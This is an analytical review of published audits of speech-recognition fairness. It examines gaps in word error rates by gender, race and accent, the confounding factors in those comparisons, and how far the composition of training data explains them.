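Two speech collections from Meta are large enough to remove much of the uncertainty caused by differences between individual speakers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tested four recognisers on Casual Conversations, in which 3,011 paid participants in the United States talk about everyday topics. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same main title, tested recognisers on Fair-Speech. Its 593 speakers, 321 women and 272 men, worded their own voice commands in answer to prompts, such as how they would search for a song.

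| Test recordings | Recogniser | WER, women | WER, men | Ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Trained on LibriSpeech | 31.8% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
| Casual Conversations | Meta, transcribed video | 11.9% | 16.3% | 1.4 |
| Casual Conversations | Meta, mostly untranscribed video | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.3 |
| Casual Conversations | Meta, larger version of the same | 7.5% | 9.9% | 1.3 |
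| Fair-Speech | Meta, transcribed video | 6.8% | 12.1% | 1.8 |
| Fair-Speech | Meta, mostly untranscribed video | 3.8% | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| Fair-Speech | Whisper small | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2.6 |
| Fair-Speech | Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0 |

Women had lower error rates in all eight comparisons. For Casual Conversations, the researchers tested the gaps by resampling speakers rather than recordings, and all four were statistically significant. They also fine-tuned two of Meta's recognisers on 248 hours of speech from the same collection. Errors fell by about 30% for both women and men in one model and by about 15% in the other, so the relative gap hardly changed. However, the experiment did not vary the shares of women and men, and the researchers did not know those shares for the original training videos.

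The gap on Fair-Speech is much wider, but Herron and colleagues argue that it is partly due to who took part. The men in the collection were far more likely than the women to be African American, and recognisers made more errors on Black speakers. Whisper large-v2, for example, had a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and about 4% for everyone else. This is confounding, in which the effect of another factor that differs between the groups is mistaken for an effect of the group itself. In a simulation by Liu, Veliche and Peng, a nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. The usual method found a significant gap between the groups in 83% of runs, although there was none.

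Veliche and colleagues had noticed the imbalance and used a mixed-effects regression, which estimated men's WER at 1.39 times women's. The regression allowed for differences between individual speakers, but gender was its only fixed factor, so it did not adjust for ethnicity.

Herron and colleagues reran the comparison with three recognisers: a mid-sized Whisper model, wav2vec 2.0 and a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. At first they found, as Veliche and colleagues had, that men had much higher error rates than women. They then dropped noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates, and compared women and men only within groups matched on age, ethnicity, first language and income. The overall gender gap vanished, though women had much higher error rates in some groups and men did in others. A puzzling gap between age groups also vanished.

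The gap between Black and white speakers did not. Black native speakers of English had the highest error rate with every recogniser. Their inclusion among native speakers also explained why recognisers had seemed to work no better for that group as a whole than for people who had learned English later. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that errors fall with linguistic distance in this collection, Fair-Speech, probably because of who the speakers are, whereas they rise in nearly every other dataset it covers.

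The reanalysis is good evidence that the twofold gap overstates any effect of gender. It is weaker evidence that there is no effect, because splitting 593 people by five labels leaves few speakers in each group. The published error rates also show that ethnicity alone cannot explain the whole gap. If Whisper large-v2 were equally accurate for women and men of the same ethnicity, and every Black speaker in Fair-Speech were a man, men's WER would be about 7.6% and women's 4.0%. The measured rates, 7.9% and 3.9%, are slightly further apart, and Fair-Speech does include Black women. The rest of the gap could come from a few men with extreme error rates, since some speakers averaged more than one error per word, or from a difference between Black men and Black women.

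*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) covers recordings of AAE speakers from several American communities. Men had a higher word error rate than women in every analysis and with every recogniser, although the difference was significant in only some cases. Men may use more features of AAE in recorded interviews, in which case the gap has more to do with dialect than with voice.

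*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) matches speakers by keeping only those with the most common value on every label except the one under study. This prevents differences due to ethnicity from being mistaken for gender differences, but the result then applies only to the most common kinds of speaker.

### From a gap to its cause

Qwen2-Audio did better on men in one test set and on women in another. Its training data were the same in both tests, so they alone cannot explain the difference. Most studies find that different recognisers tend to do badly on the same groups, so Herron and colleagues suspect that when audits disagree, the cause is usually the method or the choice of recordings. The multilingual results fit this only in part, because Whisper and SeamlessM4T often had different gaps on identical recordings of read speech. There the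 cause must lie at least partly in the models' data or design.

Auditors would need to know who was in the training data to tell whether it caused a gender gap. Attanasio and colleagues wanted to compare the gaps they found with the gender mix of the training recordings, but Meta, like OpenAI, has not released that information. Without it, an audit that finds more accurate recognition for men, like Tatman's, could reflect a shortage of women's speech in the training data or differences in voice, speaking style or microphones.

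Audits in which recognisers transcribe women more accurately than men are evidence against the claim that a shortage of women's speech in training data is the main cause of gender gaps. Such a shortage could still reduce accuracy for women, with the effect masked by women's clearer speech. To separate the two effects, researchers need to count the women and men in the training data or train the same recogniser on different mixes of the two.

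## Audits comparing accents

Audits have mixed results on whether recognisers do worse on women or men, but nearly all find gaps between accents. Recognisers make fewer errors on Mainstream US English, the prestige American variety, than on African American English, and fewer on people who grew up speaking English than on people who learned it later. The size of these gaps is much less certain, partly because researchers often compare groups whose recordings differ in more than accent. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports word error rates of 38% to 55% on recordings of 57 speakers, against the 2–4% that developers report for the "clean" part of LibriSpeech. Some of that difference must come from comparing web recordings with easy audiobooks. Better audits match the recordings or have everyone read the same text.

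### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. Their interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of sociolinguistic interviews about speakers' lives and communities. The white speakers' interviews came from a similar collection made in California. The team extracted snippets in which only the interviewee spoke and matched 2,141 from each group on age, gender and length, for a total of 19.8 hours.

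Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple the highest (45% and 23%). More than half of the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. WER was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

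Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the recognisers was responsible, starting with vocabulary. The companies do not publish their systems' word lists, so the team compiled a list for each system from all the words in its transcripts. Google's list contained 98.7% of the words spoken by the Black interviewees and 98.6% of those spoken by the white interviewees, and the results for the other systems were similar.

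Next they checked the language models, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible continuations at each point. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N−1)) × Σ log P(word i | all earlier words) )

with the sum running from the second word to the last. They could not get at the companies' own models and used three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. This was not because GPT-2 had learned the grammar of AAE: "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black interviewees had used fewer different words overall, which makes text easier to predict.

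Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The average WER across the five systems was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Because the words were the same, the team attributed the gap to the acoustic models and said the likely reason was too little training audio from Black speakers. Koenecke told Scientific American that the gap probably had many causes, of which the training data was the most likely.

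The phrase comparison is good evidence that differences in sound are enough to produce a gap. It is weaker evidence about grammar, because phrases that both groups share will rarely contain constructions particular to AAE. The paper also describes the gap on these phrases as equally large. The ratio is similar, at about 2 for the phrases and 1.8 for all the speech, but the gap is 16 percentage points for all the speech and only 10 for the phrases. Grammar could account for some of that difference, although the phrases are also made of very common words and were easier for everyone.

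No measurement supports the further step of attributing the acoustic model's weakness to its training data. A shortage of AAE recordings would make an acoustic model worse for Black speakers, but so could inaccurate transcripts of those recordings or a design that handles variation badly. Poor audio in the test would produce the same results. Nobody outside the five companies knew how much AAE their systems had been trained on.

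### Tapes, towns and matched settings

Median error rates for the Black speakers were 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, the last close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. A linguist on the project listened to 150 of the snippets and counted the features of AAE per word. The rate was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.09 in Washington and 0.05 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. This suggests that the errors depended on how people spoke rather than on their race as such.

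Fieldworkers in Princeville also recorded their 2004 interviews on cassettes, whereas those at the other sites used digital recorders. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested it by comparing the Princeville recordings with a documentary in which professional filmmakers interviewed residents of the same town. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 56% on CORAAL's Princeville recordings, 29% on 316 utterances from the film, and 25–27% at two Georgia sites that used digital recorders.

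People may speak more carefully on film, so the tape may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues also found that language models trained on the other sites' transcripts predicted Princeville's worst, so the language there was unusual too. But the comparison makes it hard to attribute Princeville's very high error rate to dialect alone. Tape cannot explain the high error rate in Washington, where the interviews in the 2020 audit were digital. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, a 2024 paper, has the same weakness because it also took its two groups from separate corpora. Its limitations section lists recording quality and transcription practice as possible contributors to the gap.

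Koenecke and colleagues had asked for comparisons within a single region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made one in Washington State. All the speakers read words in the frame "write ___ today". Averaged over four commercial systems as they stood in 2022, WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 points with Apple and Google, 2 with Amazon and zero with IBM. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could shift any of these figures.

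*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white patients in a shared setting, talking with their nurses during home visits. Amazon's general-purpose recogniser had a median WER of 50% for the Black patients and 33% for the white patients, according to a review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026).

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection from the speech company AppTek with more accents and more uniform conditions than any of these. In it, 156 people acted out unscripted calls between customers and agents over one online platform. Annotators transcribed the calls word for word and kept non-standard grammar. The team then ran 12 openly available recognisers on the calls, and the table gives their average WER.

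| Accent | WER | Accent | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | South African | 11.9% |
| General US | 7.1% | Welsh | 12.1% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | Mexican | 12.2% |
| Irish | 9.4% | Indian | 13.9% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | Scottish | 14.1% |
| African American | 10.1% | Chinese | 14.6% |
| British | 11.7% | Singaporean | 14.8% |

All 12 recognisers had a higher WER for African American speakers than for General US speakers, by 3 points on average. That is far less than the 2020 gap of 16 points, but the recognisers, speaking situation and recordings are all different, so the comparison does not measure progress. All 12 recognisers also did better on Australians than on General US speakers. A simple version of the training-data explanation would not predict this, because General US speakers surely supply far more of the English in most training collections. The Australian result may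 be due to chance, since each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers. The recognisers all transcribed the same people, so their agreement does not mean that they would do as well on another ten Australians.

### Speakers from 171 countries

The largest audits by number of speakers use the Speech Accent Archive, a collection of recordings of people reading the same short paragraph. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) tested speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on 2,713 of these recordings in 2021. The speakers came from 171 countries and had 212 first languages.

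The team scored the transcripts by word information lost (WIL) instead of WER. With H as the number of correct words,

WIL = 1 − [H / (H + S + D)] × [H / (H + S + I)]

The first fraction is the share of reference words that the recogniser got right, and the second is the share of its output that was right. If both are 90%, WIL is 0.19. Unlike WER, WIL cannot exceed 1, so it is better suited to regression.

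WIL was lower for native than for non-native English speakers with all three systems, by 0.11 with Microsoft, 0.14 with Amazon and 0.17 with Google. Among the ten most common first languages, the systems did best on English, then Dutch and German, and worst on Mandarin, Spanish and Russian. Google lets users choose among 16 national varieties of English. The team ran every recording through all 16 settings and kept each speaker's best result, which a real user could not identify without the correct transcript. This reduced Google's gap only from 0.17 to 0.14.

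DiChristofano and colleagues then tested which facts about a speaker predicted errors. Their regression included age, sex, age at starting English, how the speaker had learned it, time spent in an English-speaking country, and whether the first language was Germanic. It also included whether the speaker was born in a NATO country, as a rough measure of political closeness to the United States. Errors rose with the age at which people had started English, and were lower for people with a Germanic first language and for people born in NATO countries other than the United States. For a speaker with a WIL of 0.25, being born in one of those NATO countries was associated with a WIL 0.04 to 0.06 lower, about the same reduction the model predicts for starting English six to ten years younger. Men did very slightly worse than women with Amazon and Microsoft, and no differently with Google.

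The team reads the NATO result as a sign that recognisers reproduce an old link between language and power. The regression cannot establish this because it did not control for other possible explanations. NATO countries are mostly European, and French and Polish, for example, are related to English even though they are not Germanic. NATO membership may also go along with better English teaching, or with more speech in the companies' collections. The factors the regression did include together explained only a quarter to a third of the variation between speakers.

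DiChristofano and colleagues also object to the claim that the gap comes from a shortage of data, citing Koenecke's team by name. Two of their three reasons also concern data. People whom a product misunderstands stop using it, so the company collects less of their speech, and the speech it does collect is more likely to be mislabelled. The third reason is that ordinary training tends to favour the largest groups, as described earlier. Their objection is mostly to the hope that the gap will close by itself as companies gather more recordings.

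### Second-language speakers and larger models

Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on seven collections of L1 and L2 English. Their pooled figures mix very different material, from laboratory readings to learners' examinations. The cleanest comparison is again on the Speech Accent Archive, where all ten models made more errors on L2 speakers. The results for five sizes of Whisper show what happens as a model grows:

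| Whisper model | WER, L1 | WER, L2 | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Roll and Graham emphasise the ratio and conclude that better models make the disparity worse, but in percentage points the gap fell by more than half. By both measures, the gap changed with model size, although Roll and Graham report that all the models in the family were trained on the same recordings. Representation in the training data therefore cannot alone determine the size of the gap.

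Roll and Graham also grouped speakers by first language. With NVIDIA's Canary-1B, mean WER was about 10% for people whose first language uses tone to distinguish words, as Mandarin and Vietnamese do, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress accent. Chan and colleagues reported a tone-language gap on the Speech Accent Archive in 2022. Roll and Graham suggest that speakers carry pitch patterns from their first language into English. However, the comparison does not control for how well people spoke English or when they learned it, and Spanish and Russian, two of the three first languages with the worst results on the commercial systems DiChristofano tested, are not tonal.

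Recognisers for other languages also do badly on L2 speakers. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested 12 systems on Dutch and Flemish speech. For most of them, speakers' proficiency affected accuracy more than region, age or gender did. However, most of the L2 adults were beginners, and the recognisers did much better on those living in Flanders than on those at similar levels in the Netherlands, so an L2 gap measured on one set of learners may not apply to another.

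The newest voice models, which answer in speech, also show accent gaps. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a test of two closed models on comprehension questions asked by synthetic voices. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 93.8% right when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent, on identical texts.

### Sixteen systems, 2021 to 2025

None of these audits follows the gap over time. *Connecting the Dots*, published by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues in October 2026, was the first long comparison. It covered 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech through several versions of Whisper to Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual. The team avoided test sets that the developers had used, and chose eight that label accents and include speakers of a standard variety. In seven of them, the standard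 was Mainstream US English and most of the other speakers had learned English as a second language. The eighth covered accents of Britain and Ireland, with southern British English as the standard.

The accent gap in each dataset is the WER of the accent with the highest average WER across all systems, minus the WER of the standard accent. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Correlating the size of the gap with the systems' release order showed that it shrank significantly in two of the eight datasets. In one of these, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the British and Irish set, the gap widened again with each of the last few releases and ended at its four-year average.

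The team also took every pair of systems in which the later one had a higher WER on a given accent, and averaged the increases. This "mean degradation" was larger for the chosen minority accent than for the standard accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. The worst case was the change from Whisper large-v2 to MMS, a 2023 Meta system built to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points.

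Several features of the design make the gaps look larger or more lasting than they may be for a typical speaker with a minority accent:

- **The worst accent.** Choosing the worst-served group is reasonable for anyone who wants no group left behind, but it also picks out bad luck. The collection behind four of the eight datasets has 102 L2 speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five each. Suppose all 21 groups were equally hard to recognise, and individuals' error rates had the standard deviation of 15 points used in the earlier calculations. The worst group would still come out about 13 points above the average by chance.
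- **Different kinds of system.** MMS did not replace Whisper, and nobody who needed an English transcript had to switch to it. Zhang and colleagues found it among the two weakest of their 12 systems on Dutch. Its attempt at "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", from a Vietnamese speaker, began "wit dou a doubt". A single jump of 65 points also adds about 4 points to an average over 16 systems.
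- **Few independent tests.** The eight datasets are parts of only four collections. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate decline could easily go undetected.
- **Weak controls.** For the spontaneous-speech set, the American standard is a single recording that one of the researchers made. In the British and Irish set, all the Irish speakers are men, while the other accents have equal numbers of women and men.

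The Irish result contrasts with the call-centre audit, where all 12 recognisers did better on Irish than on British speakers. The British group in that audit was not limited to southern speakers, but the difference in results suggests that the choice of speakers determined which accent came last.

Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the systems came from different teams with different aims, and say they wanted to describe the field rather than compare methods. A fairer test of progress would follow one product through its updates. Such evidence is thin, but it does not contradict their findings. Zhang and colleagues, who retested Microsoft's Dutch recognisers after a year, report that companies' updates do not always narrow the differences between groups. In the AppTek results, however, the WER for Indian speakers fell from 33.0% with Whisper large-v2 to 11.9% with large-v3, while for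 Australians it fell only from 9.3% to 8.1%. The large improvement for Indian speakers also supports the point that error rates for minority accents vary far more. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), an audit of British accents in spoken banking queries, likewise reports that one model's error rate rose sharply for Scottish speakers.

### Choice of benchmarks

Metzger and colleagues attribute this instability to the benchmarks, or standard test sets, that developers use to check their systems. In the technical reports for the 16 systems, they counted 61 evaluations, only 12 of which used a test set designed with accent diversity in mind. The developers of MMS, Omnilingual and WavLM (a Microsoft model from 2021) used no such test set. Mainstream US English was always included, often in both read speech and conversation.

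Developers use benchmarks to show improvements and to check that nothing has broken. A team whose main aim is to add languages will accept a slightly worse score in English but will notice a much worse one. If accented speakers are missing from the test, or make up only a few per cent of a large average, the team won't notice a collapse in accuracy for them and will release the system anyway. The researchers argue that the choice of benchmarks therefore acts as an unofficial language policy, because it determines whose English a system must recognise accurately.

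The mechanism is plausible, and the two massively multilingual systems that slipped most had no accent tests. But they also differ from Whisper in design, purpose and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of testing. Canary-Qwen's developers included three accent-diverse sets among their nine test sets, but the model still did worse than earlier versions of Whisper on Nkore speakers, by 6.7 points on one set and 10.1 on another. Accent tests may help only with the accents they include.

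This argument helps explain why training data contains too little speech from some groups, since a team that never measures a group's error rate has little reason to collect more of that group's speech. But the gap would also grow with no change in the data if developers, choosing between models trained on the same recordings, kept picking the one that did better on American speech.

### Growing collections, lasting gaps

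A gap that lasts while training collections grow does not necessarily count against the training-data explanation, because the effect of new hours depends on whose speech they contain. In the invented example given earlier, with equal floors, ten times as much speech for both groups halved the gap, from 3.6 points to 1.8. But if only group A's hours grow tenfold and group B's stay at 1,000, B's error rate does not change and the gap widens to 5.6 points, with unequal representation as its only cause.

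Some public collections look like the second case. VoxPopuli, the European Parliament corpus, has 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, including 29 hours of English with a European accent. Metzger and colleagues also cite counts of Common Voice in which Mainstream US English is by far the most common accent. But unequal floors would also produce a lasting gap.

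## Comparing who is in the training data with who is misrecognised

Few studies have both counted the speakers in a recogniser's training data and measured its errors on each group.

### French radio and television

The fullest comparison for gender comes from French news. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, trained a classical recogniser on about 100 hours of radio and television. Women made up 33% of the 2,506 speakers but only 23% of the speaking time, or 22.5 hours against 75.5 for men. French broadcasting itself was unbalanced, as the country's regulator reported that women were 40% of the speakers on air in 2017, and 29% in the early evening, when audiences are large.

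The team tested the recogniser on another 70 hours with 1,268 speakers and calculated a word error rate for each speaker in each episode. The average rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men, as the training-data explanation would predict.

They then divided the speakers by role and by type of speech. "Anchors", mostly presenters, each accounted for more than 1% of both a programme's turns and its speaking time. Occasional speakers, mostly guests, fell below 1% on both. Prepared programmes were mostly news, while spontaneous ones included debates and entertainment shows. The training data contained only prepared speech. The table gives medians, which are less sensitive than averages to a few very bad transcripts.

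| Speakers in the test | Median WER, women | Median WER, men | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% | 10 |
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% | −3 |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% | 24 |

Every row has the same recogniser and the same training data, yet the gap runs from 3 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's, so women's share of the data cannot determine the gap by itself. Garnerin and colleagues call the results for prepared speech similar because they counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant. The p-value here was 0.005, so by the usual standard women did significantly better. But their test treated every appearance by the same person as separate evidence, which makes all their p-values too small.

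Professional speech is one likely reason for the pattern. Anchors speak clearly, often from a script, and sound like the news programmes in the training data. If women appear more often as occasional speakers than as anchors, an average over all speakers mixes the effect of gender with the effect of role. But the difference in the training data was small, with women making up 29% of anchors and 34% of occasional speakers. The gender gap is also wide among occasional speakers alone, so the mix of roles probably explains little of it.

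The amount of speech from each person may matter more. The recogniser used speaker adaptation, which uses a person's own recordings to estimate how to transform their audio to better fit the acoustic model. A presenter with hundreds of turns provides far more material for this than a guest with two. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that women's voices initially fitted the model less well because it was trained mostly on men, and that adaptation corrected this for presenters but not for guests. If so, the shortage of women's speech did cause harm, but adaptation hid it in the presenters' results. The team proposed checking this by switching adaptation off, but did not do so in this study.

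The choice of programmes also makes the results harder to interpret. Spontaneous speech came from only seven shows, which made up about 14 of the test's 71 hours, and the gender gap was not the same in all of them. Women had a higher average WER than men on the arts programme *Le Masque et la Plume* but a lower one on *La Place du Village*. The researchers compared women and men within each role and within each type of speech, but not within each combination of the two. The gap among occasional speakers and the gap in spontaneous speech may therefore be largely the same gap.

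Garnerin and colleagues conclude that training a recogniser on unbalanced data produces gender bias. But they used only one training mix, so they had no balanced recogniser for comparison, and women might have fared just as badly on the debate shows after training on equal hours. They also cite Adda-Decker and Lamel, who in 2005 found lower error rates for women on both broadcast news and telephone calls, in French and in English. One explanation offered then was that more of the men on air were not professional speakers. Garnerin's team later ran a better test by varying women's share of the training data directly.

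### Audiobook readers and accents

For accents, the counts are much rougher. *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2021) used Common Voice to test a recogniser trained on 44,500 hours of English audiobooks from LibriVox, a volunteer project. Error rates were lowest for speakers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand. They were up to 10 points higher for accents that differ more from American and British English, such as Asian ones. The team concluded that accuracy favoured the accents most common in the training corpus.

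The audiobooks have no accent labels, so Cámbara and colleagues relied on a table of readers' accents on the LibriVox wiki. The table suggested that 48 readers were from the United States and Canada, 26 from the United Kingdom, and one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. If those 74 North American and British readers had recorded the whole collection, they would have averaged about 600 hours each, so the table must cover only a fraction of the readers. The paper gives no count for Ireland or New Zealand, whose accents had some of the lowest error rates.

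The test groups also varied widely in size, with 3,747 American speakers but only 33 each from Wales and Singapore, and 22 from the West Indies and Bermuda. If individuals' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier calculations, comparing 33 speakers with thousands can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, so the ranking of the small groups means little. The Indian group, with 1,068 speakers, does not have this problem, but Indian English is rare on the wiki's table and sounds different from the accents that dominate it, and either could raise the error rate.

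### Supported and unsupported accents

In *Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*, Chan, Choe and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of training data and linguistic structure. They tested Otter, a commercial transcription service, on 24 varieties of English, 21 of them non-native. The team used Otter's published list of supported accents as a proxy for the accents in its training data. The WER was lower for supported varieties than for unsupported ones, but within both groups Otter did better on people whose first language is not tonal. The team concluded that adding varieties to the training data may help, but that some bias may come from linguistic structure.

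Otter's list of supported accents is a weak substitute for a count of the hours of training speech in each accent. A companion study quotes the list as naming American, Canadian, Indian, Chinese, Russian, British, Scottish, Italian, German, Swiss, Irish, Scandinavian and "other European accents", without amounts. Otter may have listed some accents because its recogniser already handled them well, in which case support is a result of low error rates rather than their cause. Most of the listed accents are European, so the supported speakers tend to have first languages related to English. If Otter was trained on much less Chinese-accented speech than German-accented speech, a shortage of data could explain the tone effect among supported accents.

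DiChristofano and colleagues take the opposite view on structure, asserting without testing it that "there is no technical barrier" to a recogniser that works well on any particular accent. The two views are compatible if an accent further from the rest of the training data simply needs more hours to reach the same accuracy. For example, a recogniser might need more hours of Vietnamese-accented speech than Dutch-accented speech to reach the same minimum error rate. Equal hours would then leave a gap, which enough extra hours of Vietnamese-accented speech would close.

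The companion study, *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes* (Choe, Chen and colleagues, 2022), examined which sounds Otter got wrong. The team ran 1,227 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive through Otter, then used a pronouncing dictionary to convert both the reference text and Otter's output into sequences of sounds, which could be compared sound by sound. If Otter writes "asked" for "ask", the whole word counts as wrong, but only one sound differs.

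Languages such as Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese do not allow consonant clusters, like the *sk* in "ask", at the start or end of a syllable. For speakers of such languages, Otter made about 0.4 more cluster errors per person than the average across the team's four language types. The team also counted confusions between consonants such as *g* and *k*, as when Otter writes "back" for "bag". These were rarest for speakers whose first language makes the distinction in the same way as English, such as German. Otter seemed to make more of them for Mandarin and Cantonese speakers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.075).

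Vowel errors also tended to occur where the speaker's first language makes fewer distinctions than English. Vietnamese lacks the contrast between the vowels of "bit" and "beat", and Otter transcribed one Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab". An Arabic speaker's "Stella" became "stealer". This evidence comes from plots showing where the errors cluster, and is less formal than the evidence on consonants.

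These patterns are hard to attribute to poor microphones or chance. But they fit the training-data explanation as well as the structural one, because a recogniser trained on many Vietnamese speakers could have learned which words their vowels stand for. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023) interpret such errors this way in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*. They found that pronunciations that were rare or absent in the training data led to the same misrecognitions across speakers with the same first language. Human annotators also usually agreed with the recogniser about which sound had replaced the expected one, which suggests that the recogniser often detected the sound correctly but could not match it to the right word.

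### Counts in public collections

The make-up of Common Voice, which developers use for both training and testing, is public. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 speakers. Men recorded 43% of the clips and women 18%, while the other 39% have no declared gender. Women's true share of the clips could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Women recorded 29% of the clips labelled as male or female, but make up about 23% of the speakers who recorded them. The average woman therefore recorded more than the average man, the reverse of the pattern in the French broadcasts.

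The gender balance varies by language. In Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, women supplied 11% of the French clips and men 57%. The figures are 31% and 55% in the Spanish datasheet, and 20% and 52% in the Catalan one. Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022) reports that at least 45% of the gender tags were female in nine languages, including Marathi and Luganda.

As a rough test, the next table compares the number of English clips and speakers for each accent with the average error rates of the 12 open recognisers in the AppTek call-centre audit. The accent labels do not match perfectly. For example, AppTek's groups for the first two rows are General US and British.

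| Accent | Clips in Common Voice | Speakers | WER in call-centre audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 572,552 | 10,918 | 7.1% |
| England | 203,338 | 3,419 | 11.7% |
| India and South Asia | 152,535 | 3,011 | 13.9% |
| Canada | 98,459 | 1,214 | 9.9% |
| Australia | 69,328 | 941 | 6.2% |
| Scotland | 68,091 | 267 | 14.1% |
| Southern Africa | 60,057 | 429 | 11.9% |
| Ireland | 11,204 | 266 | 9.4% |
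| Singapore | 4,712 | 110 | 14.8% |
| Wales | 3,032 | 119 | 12.1% |

Accents with more clips tend to have lower error rates, but the rank correlation is only −0.42, or −0.49 when counting speakers instead of clips. Neither is statistically significant, which would require about −0.65 with ten accents. India has more than twice as many clips as Australia but also more than twice the error rate. Developers also draw on collections other than Common Voice, so these counts are a poor guide to what any of the 12 recognisers learned from. The weak correlation does not refute the training-data explanation, but it gives it little support.

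An accent's share of the clips can also be very different from its share of the speakers. Scotland and Ireland have almost the same number of speakers, but Scotland has six times as many clips. In Mozilla's Spanish datasheet for release 25.0, the Mexican accent accounts for 52% of the clips but 5% of the speakers, so a recogniser trained on these recordings would get a lot of Mexican Spanish from 1,379 people.

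Some groups, such as speakers of African American English (AAE), have no category in the English datasheet, so their errors can't be compared with their number of clips. Markl and McNulty's *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) reports that DeepSpeech, which Mozilla trained on Common Voice, performs significantly worse on AAE and Indian English than on Mainstream US English. The Indian English result fits the counts, since American clips outnumber Indian ones by nearly four to one in the current release.

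Transgender and non-binary speakers are almost absent from the training data. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 94,911 speakers in Common Voice 22.0 had chosen either label. The March 2026 English release lists 28 such speakers, with 557 clips, or about 49 minutes of speech. Sheppard and colleagues also point out that Meta's Fair-Speech and the second version of its Casual Conversations, both of which have detailed labels, are available only for evaluation. Developers may use them to measure a gap but not to train models.

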